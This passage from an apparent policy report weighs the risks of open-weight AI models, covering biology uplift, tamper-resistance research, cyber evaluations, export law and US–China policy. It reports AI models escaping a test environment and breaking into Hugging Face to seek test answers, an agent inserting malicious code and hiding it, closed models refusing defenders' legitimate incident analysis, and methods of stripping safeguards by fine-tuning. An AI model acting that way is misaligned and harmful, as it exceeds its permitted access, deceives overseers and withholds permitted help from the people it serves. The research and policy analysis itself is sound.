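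The result is also dated. In July 2025, a month before the test, OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, and open models have had more than a year since then to catch up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, but this does not show whether its answers would work. To find out, its developer or an outside group would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment. However, Casper and colleagues found no tests of altered versions in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models.

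### Safeguards that survive release

If developers could build safeguards that attackers cannot remove, much of the dispute would disappear. Training a model to refuse does not achieve this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses against tampering. They managed to undo the safeguards of all 21 while preserving at least 90 percent of each model's score on a test of general ability. They also cite an earlier review of such defenses. Developers of the defenses often reported that they survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers broke even the best ones within several hundred. (A step is one adjustment of the model's weights.)

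Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and trains it not to share that knowledge. The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one version on the full collection of text and others on the same collection after removing documents that seemed related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

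The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but much worse on questions about biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, so a business that adapted such a model would not undo the filtering by accident.

How thoroughly a developer filters training data seems to matter a lot. OpenAI cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, and the model's biology scores were roughly as high as expected without the cut.

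#### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine. But a person who can find the right passage could also read it, which limits the added risk. A second defense made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined supplied passages with fine-tuning.

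Filtering training data also works better for facts than for attitudes. A model needs specific documents to learn how a particular virus behaves, but it can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost anywhere in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that an earlier model trained on less toxic text was not consistently harder to corrupt.

The amount of fine-tuning that the filtered models withstood was also small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of one such attack at about $50 in rented computing. The training text is much harder to get. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless material. A small group might be unable to assemble a truly dangerous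 dataset, but if anyone published one, everyone else could carry out the attack for about $50.

#### Tamper resistance in 2026

Several studies in 2026 tried to make filtering harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed words and word pieces instead of whole documents, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing this took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a leading method that erases knowledge after training. The advantage grew with the size of the model. But under both methods, restoring the knowledge in larger models took a smaller share of the compute used for the original training, which is a bad sign for the very large models that people worry about most.

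Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge during training. A model with 1 billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the computing would still cost only about $1,000, but the attacker would need some 6 billion tokens. There may not be that much good text on a narrow and dangerous subject, although an attacker could reuse the same text several times.

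Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of a leading model. The largest version of gpt-oss is more than a hundred times the size of the model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, and they used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. *Protein Language Models* reports a more encouraging result for specialized biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to 3 billion weights worse at handling those proteins without affecting their performance on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

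*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds a theoretical objection by proving that even perfect filtering does not determine how quickly a model will learn the missing material later. Two models can lack the same material, and one may still learn it much faster than the other. A regulator therefore could not approve a model just because its developer had filtered the data. Someone would have to attack the model and measure how long it resisted.

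### What open and closed models can do in a cyberattack

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. The most detailed public comparison with an open model came three months later, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

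One of the tests simulates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

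The other test uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did not do this for any of them.

These results support the claim that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, but they are less reassuring about what a criminal could do with it. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate between less than 1 percent and about 45 percent, and an attacker can try more than once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. Both institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

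The institutes also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. For a criminal without special access, the closed models' advantage is therefore smaller than the measured one, and the open model could even be more useful.

### How far behind open models are

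Evaluators measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. The low end of UK AISI's range for GLM-5.2 comes from narrow hacking tasks, and the high end comes from longer simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 did only as well as a closed model from November 2025. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models in the same way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's own measurements, the latest of which covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

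| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Overall | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. UK AISI's figure has fallen from the six to ten months it measured for earlier open models. But Epoch AI's overall figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and its October figure for hacking is at the top of UK AISI's range. The evaluators use different tests, and changes of a month or two may mean little.

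Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. It finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosting rather than from training for the tests, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a slightly worse version of the model.

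A lag in months is also a poor guide to how long open developers will need to match a sudden jump. If Mythos Preview had been an ordinary advance, a lag of six to seven months would have put an open model at its level in October or November 2026. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the jump was not ordinary, at least for turning software flaws into attacks.

#### The time defenders have

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to prepare, so a shorter lag gives them less time. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and a hospital installs the necessary updates in June. If open models gain the same ability in August, the hospital is ready. If they gain it in May, anyone can attack the hospital for a month with a model that nobody monitors. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four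 months ago* reports that UK AISI gave this warning.

Defenders sometimes have only days to act. Firefox's programmers publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by shipping updates faster or publishing the code later, but they need to know about the danger. They could have learned of it months earlier from a closed model with the same ability.

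A lag of a few months would help much less in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to prepare than a software update.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never planned to release. For the test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

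After Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, its staff first tried to investigate it with frontier models from commercial providers, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Analyzing the attack meant submitting large numbers of the attacker's real commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) also reports the refusals but does not name the American company whose model refused.

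The attack in this incident came from closed models held by one of the best-resourced AI companies, so keeping weights private did not prevent it. The defenders needed help immediately and got it only from a model they could run themselves. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face was already using them when the two security teams made contact.

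This incident offers only limited support for open weights, however. The closed models could do the work but refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. A developer can solve that problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a program after the incident. If many companies had such access before an attack, they would have less need for an open model. Closed models would still refuse to help small companies that never thought to apply.

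GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse, and that also makes it useful to attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One incident at a company full of AI experts is not enough to show which of them is right about hospitals.

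### Harm that has already happened

The clearest harm from open models comes from image generators, which are much smaller than the language models in this dispute. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, has about 1 billion weights and runs on a gaming computer. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal. The analysts found that offenders favored Stable Diffusion, which can be run offline without any company noticing.

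In May 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of such images. Investigators learned of him because Instagram, where he allegedly shared the images, reported his account. The model's developer did not detect the activity.

Adults are victims too. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable image-model variants made to depict particular people. About 96 percent of the variants depicted women, and many were meant for making sexual images. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, but it is too large for the users to be only a few specialists.

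Closed models have caused the same kind of harm. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, a closed model from xAI, made large numbers of sexualized images of real women and some of children. After regulators in several countries objected, xAI restricted the feature for everyone. Nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded years ago, so new limits on release would not remove this danger.

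#### Hacking cases and what they leave out

The best-documented AI-assisted hacking campaigns involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic detected the campaign, closed the accounts and told the victims.

This record is biased toward closed models, because their developers can watch for misuse and publish what they find. If the same group had used an open model on its own computers, investigators might have taken the attack for the work of skilled people. A count of known cases therefore cannot show which kind of model criminals use more.

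The evidence on misuse of open language models is mostly indirect. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open models even though Meta's license forbade it. They also report that thousands of open models without their safeguards are available on Hugging Face. Many users may want these models for fiction or research, however. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told one such model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but a beginner in the laboratory trial could have received an equally confident answer and still failed.

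MacCarthy also lists cases in which models misbehaved without anyone intending harm. Publishing the weights does not cause such behavior. In one case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then to hide what it had done. In another, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

### Results that would change minds

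For biology, a larger laboratory trial would help most. It could give one group the internet, a second a closed model with its usual safeguards, and a third an open model without safeguards. The difference in success rates between the second and third groups would show the added risk from open weights, which no trial has yet measured. If 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Those groups would be four times as large as in the earlier trial, but the cost would be small compared with training a frontier model.

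If the third group did no better than the second, supporters of limits would lose their main argument about current models. If it did much better, people who favor free release could no longer say that open models add little to what criminals can already get. In either case, researchers would need to repeat the test as models improved.

Supporters of limits would be more willing to accept release if there were a convincing defense against tampering. Such a defense would have to stop an outside team with a million dollars and a good dataset from restoring dangerous knowledge to a frontier-size model. So far, outside teams have usually broken new defenses much faster than the inventors expected. If a defense also failed in a test at that scale, the case for withholding the models most capable in biology would be stronger.

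The most useful evidence on hacking would show what criminals do after the developer of a closed model bans them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI know which accounts they have closed, and the police sometimes learn what those people did next. If most gave up or went back to older methods, open models would matter less than their critics fear. If most switched to an open model such as GLM-5.3 and carried on, monitoring closed models would protect far fewer people than it seems to.

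## Whether limits on open weights can be enforced

Even if evidence clearly showed that open weights add to misuse, a limit would be justified only if governments could enforce it. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". Export controls traditionally apply at the border, but a limit could also apply to the developer, the websites that share models, the cloud companies that run them or the businesses that use them.

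### Five places to apply a limit

Before release, a government has to deal with only one company and one set of files. It can require tests, order a delay or forbid publication, and a company with staff, offices and investors has a lot to lose by disobeying. Unless someone steals the weights, a limit at this stage keeps copies from spreading. But it works only on developers within the government's jurisdiction, which for the United States excludes a laboratory in Beijing.

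After a model is released, the US government could order Hugging Face, an American hosting company, to remove it. But people could still get the model elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China, and people can pass files directly to each other with BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down. MacCarthy therefore overstates the government's control when arguing that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach.

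A hosting site also has to recognize the banned model. The simplest method is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded file and compare it with the hashes of banned files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the site would miss a fine-tuned or compressed copy unless it compared the weights themselves.

A small test of whether such limits can be enforced came in May 2025, when Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. People use these models to make sexual pictures of real women. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face.

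Cloud companies can enforce limits more easily on models they offer themselves, because they know which model it is and can stop offering it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often better placed to act against misuse than officials applying export controls. But a customer can also rent an empty server and load a private copy of a model, and cloud companies told the Commerce Department in 2024 that they generally can't see what such customers run. A small group may not need a cloud company to run a model.

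Businesses would probably obey a ban on business use, because companies with lawyers and auditors tend to follow the law. Such a ban could keep sensitive data away from a distrusted model or deprive the model's developer of customers. It would do little against criminals, as Amodei pointed out when he rejected a ban on Chinese models.

Limits on open weights are hardest to enforce at the border, because people can download a model without it passing through customs. Downloading a compressed trillion-weight model takes about 67 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection.

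After release, a ban can make a model harder to find and riskier to use, but cannot get rid of it. MacCarthy thinks a ban is still worthwhile, and compares it to laws against guns, copyright infringement and sexual images of children. Guns are a poor comparison because, unlike a model, a gun can't be copied in an hour. The other two are closer, and although neither law has eliminated the material it covers, both keep much of it off ordinary websites.

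How much a partly effective ban helps depends on the type of misuse. If a ban stopped nine in ten people from getting a model that makes fake nude pictures, there would be far fewer victims. But the people it failed to stop would tend to be the most determined, and one such group might be enough to carry out a biological attack.

### What US export law covers

Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, US export controls generally don't apply to software and technology once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting them on an open website. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to First Amendment values and notes a similar one for "informational materials" in sanctions law.

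The exclusion is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and, under a 2020 rule, for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. Weights resemble the gun files in that a machine can use them without anyone reading them. A government that wanted to license open weights could try to add a third exception, but would have to defend it in court.

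The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to the export-control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It allowed companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule did not control open weights, or the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model.

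The practical reason for exempting open weights, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the controls. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, so if a Chinese company had published a more powerful model than any before it, some American closed models would have dropped off the control list. This has some logic, because a spy gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But it made the list of controlled models depend partly on developers that BIS did not regulate.

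BIS never enforced the control list's entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed the entry in November 2026, so the list no longer has an entry for model weights of any kind.

BIS could still try to stop a particular release before it happens. According to Lawfare, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Unpublished weights would not qualify for the exclusion, and the Harvard Law Review essay says access to weights is "probably" a release of technology under export law. A letter about unpublished weights might therefore be easier to defend than one about access to a model on its developer's servers, which the government tried in June 2026.

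### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the early 1990s, the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it, which could include posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech. In 1999, an appeals panel found the licensing scheme an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had no clear criteria or firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

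The appeals court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the court ruled again. The same year, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Opponents of limits on open weights can argue that requiring a license to publish a model is the same kind of restraint, since researchers learn from the weights and publish work based on them.

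The counter-argument is that the judges protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights that way. The government can also regulate some effects of protected speech. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

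Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections. Judging by the encryption cases, these would include clear criteria, a short deadline for officials and quick court review. Mandatory testing with these protections would have a much better chance of surviving a lawsuit than a confidential letter.

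### The order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's most serious attempt to control who could use AI models applied to closed ones. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Anthropic had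 an interest in playing down the problem, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

The letter's legal basis was weak. One provision it cited allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. The other concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown notes that the letter also departed from BIS's earlier opinions on remote access. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

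The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a person who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not the weights or the code. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the essay points out that, under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

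#### How the order ended

Commerce partly relented on June 26. A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies.

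Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. According to the broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to certain conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Bove reports that Anthropic also said it would give the government new frontier models to test before release. The Australian Computer Society reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the license requirement.

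*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. That probably contributed, but the government also got something in return for lifting the restriction. It could bargain because Anthropic could switch the models off and wanted to switch them on again, whereas a developer cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

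#### What it showed about checking users

To comply with the order, Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Techzine reports that the company had no immediate way to verify identities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that account for users' nationality.

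Anthropic had already begun preparing to check some users. A privacy policy it published on June 8, four days before the order, allows it to collect images of passports and other identity documents, photos or videos of users' faces, and templates of their facial geometry, according to The State of AI. Techzine says the revised policy does not apply to business customers, including those that connect their own software to Anthropic's models. A nationality check would have a large gap unless those businesses checked their users too, because one of them might run an app with a million users.

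Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At $39 per check, the figure the Commerce Department used for cloud accounts in 2024, verifying 200 million people would cost $7.8 billion. Automated checks should cost much less, but Anthropic would still have to protect a huge collection of identity documents and turn away people who lacked the required ones.

The June 26 exemption was far easier to apply. It named organizations and covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to establish each person's nationality. This suggests identity checks can work for a release to a few hundred vetted organizations, even at short notice. They are much harder to apply to a consumer product, and no developer can apply them to weights that people pass to one another.

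### Laws and policies on open release

#### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, in 2024, came closer to limiting open release than any other American state bill. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage, and to have a way to shut their models down. The shutdown requirement in an early version alarmed open-weight developers because they can't shut down a model that others have downloaded. Legislators amended the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control.

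The bill also contained a customer check. It applied to operators of clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the size in President Biden's order. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
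- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

These duties resembled Egan and Heim's scheme and applied to Americans as well as foreigners. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, and warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, though lowering the threshold to cover smaller models would have brought many more developers under the bill.

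#### The European Union's exemption

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source license does not have to do this, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

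The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The imaginary company's model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would keep the exemption but would normally lose it if training had taken twice as much compute.

These rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese developers. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall of an open model could remove the official copy and discourage European companies from using the model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

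#### Washington since 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to publish weights. A few weeks later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios contrasted this with the previous year, when, he said, Washington had been debating a ban, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The executive order of June 2, 2026, did not change that policy on open weights, since it created only a voluntary process for reviewing new models. A testing framework followed in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not published it and that it was unclear which models it covered. MacCarthy attributes the reported exemption for American open-weight models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobbying group, the Little Tech Association, and thinks the exemption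 probably extends to Chinese models.

MacCarthy also calls the program "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate might face export controls. For closed models, the June order made that threat credible. If open models are exempt, their developers face less pressure to submit to testing, even though they cannot correct a mistake after release.

Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's wider technology strategy from August doesn't mention open weights either, though it lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy. The White House says in the strategy that its lists are not comprehensive, and it still has to produce a separate AI plan.

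### Measures against Chinese models

Possible measures against Chinese open models include sanctions and liability for hosting companies, both discussed in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The measures differ considerably in what they could achieve.

The Entity List restricts what companies may export to a listed organization, which can make it harder for a listed developer to get American chips for its next model. It does not stop Americans from downloading the weights the developer releases. BIS put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, but Hugging Face could still use Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in in July 2026.

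Treasury sanctions would go further by barring Americans from doing business with a developer. However, the law behind most sanctions doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", and developers could argue that weights qualify. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on the same limit to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

Commerce can also restrict technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024, it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The software became much less useful after the ban because it needed constant updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. This power also rests on the sanctions law, so the same argument about informational materials could be raised against it.

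Procurement bans are legally simpler, because a government can decide what its own staff use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. Such bans can protect official data, especially from an app that sends it to China, but they don't apply to private users.

The mildest measure is a public warning. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Such a warning can help businesses choose a safer model or add their own protections, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the model.

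As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have banned downloads of Chinese model weights or made American companies liable for hosting them. The November rule on remote access may make it harder for Chinese developers to train their next models, but it does not restrict Americans' use of existing ones.

### Would American limits be futile?

The usual argument against an American limit is that attackers would download a Chinese model instead. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models and says most such models are Chinese.

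Raschka's estimates for December 3 put Amazon's Ergo 84 days behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gives a rough idea of how long a limit in one country could delay attackers. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could still have used the better Chinese model, so the limit would not have delayed them. If China had stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers might have had to wait up to 84 days for an equally good open model, assuming Amazon kept the same pace and nobody else published one sooner.

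On general ability, the argument that a purely American limit would be futile is correct for now. It is weaker if an American model, even one that is not the best overall, is the best open model at something dangerous. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, beat its Chinese rivals at troubleshooting laboratory work. The argument would also weaken if American companies retook the lead, because a law written while they were behind would then have more effect.

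The argument also applies more to bans than to tests. Testing an American model would show what its weights could do if misused, and defenders could use the results to prepare for Chinese models of similar ability. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would probably hold back American innovation without doing much about foreign risks, and would do little about misuse by Americans. Testing before release avoids some of these problems, because most models would pass and anyone could then download them.

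The United States also has some influence over Chinese releases, because developers that want American chips may have to accept American conditions. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, for example, appears to restrict publishing models trained on chips rented in China. But to enforce this condition, BIS would have to establish which chips a developer had used, and a developer could avoid it by training on Chinese chips or on chips obtained earlier.

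MacCarthy suggests requiring safety tests before any model, foreign or domestic, can be sold in the American market. This would matter to a Chinese company that earns money from American customers, but less to one that gives its weights away for influence or prestige. He regards cooperation with China as the real solution to the problem of foreign servers and developers, and argues that exempting open models from American tests gives away a bargaining chip.

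### Signs of caution in China

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Lawfare suggests that China has its own reasons to worry about companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Criminals could use them against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones.

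On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. This was China's first clear step toward controlling exports of large models. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 AI, Biomedical and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that the restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights).

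The draft largely spares open release. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would remain outside the controls. Future open-source releases would get automatic licenses, which in practice means that a company could publish almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *The Ministry of Commerce Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue*, an article from the state news agency Xinhua. The draft's definition of an export differs from the one Commerce used against Anthropic:

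| How a foreign user gets a large model | China's October 2026 draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's servers | Not an export of the model | Generally not an export, but the June 2026 letter treated it as one |
| Weights installed on a foreign customer's machines | Export that needs a license if the model is restricted | No specific control on weights since November 2026 |
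| Weights published online | Automatic license for new releases | Outside export controls once published |

Chinese companies could therefore sell access to their best models abroad without a license, but might need one to transfer the weights privately. The draft seems better suited to protecting valuable technology while preserving the influence that open models bring than to keeping weights away from criminals. A ministry concerned mainly with criminals would have little reason to make publishing weights easier than transferring them privately to a known customer.

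Other parts of the draft clearly address misuse. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Xie and Huang quote the ministry's concern that hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure. A capable general-purpose model can do both kinds of work, and the ministry's public explanation does not make clear whether the developer of such a model could still get an automatic license. If interpreted strictly, the draft could block the release of the models that most worry Western security agencies.

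The ministry accepted comments until November 15. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Licensing Chinese technology for use abroad is one example of what they must register, but the notice does not specify whether an open-source license counts. If it does, officials will learn in advance which weights a company intends to publish and why.

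Some developers have become more careful without being required to. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.3 in stages, although Moonshot and others have continued to publish very capable models. An automatic license does not commit Beijing to approving every future release, since the ministry could later require a proper review of models above a certain capability. Such a review would weaken the claim that American limits are futile, because the main foreign alternatives might no longer be released.

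## Effects on competition

Critics say that identity checks for users of AI chips and limits on open-weight models both favor large American firms. The checks cost a small cloud provider proportionally more than a large one, and the limits could remove some of the cheapest competitors to closed models.

### What identity checks cost small providers

The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that its proposed rule on cloud customers would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed that each provider would need about 274 hours (seven weeks of one employee's time) to set up its checks and 91 hours a year to keep them up to date. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work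 and more than $1 million.

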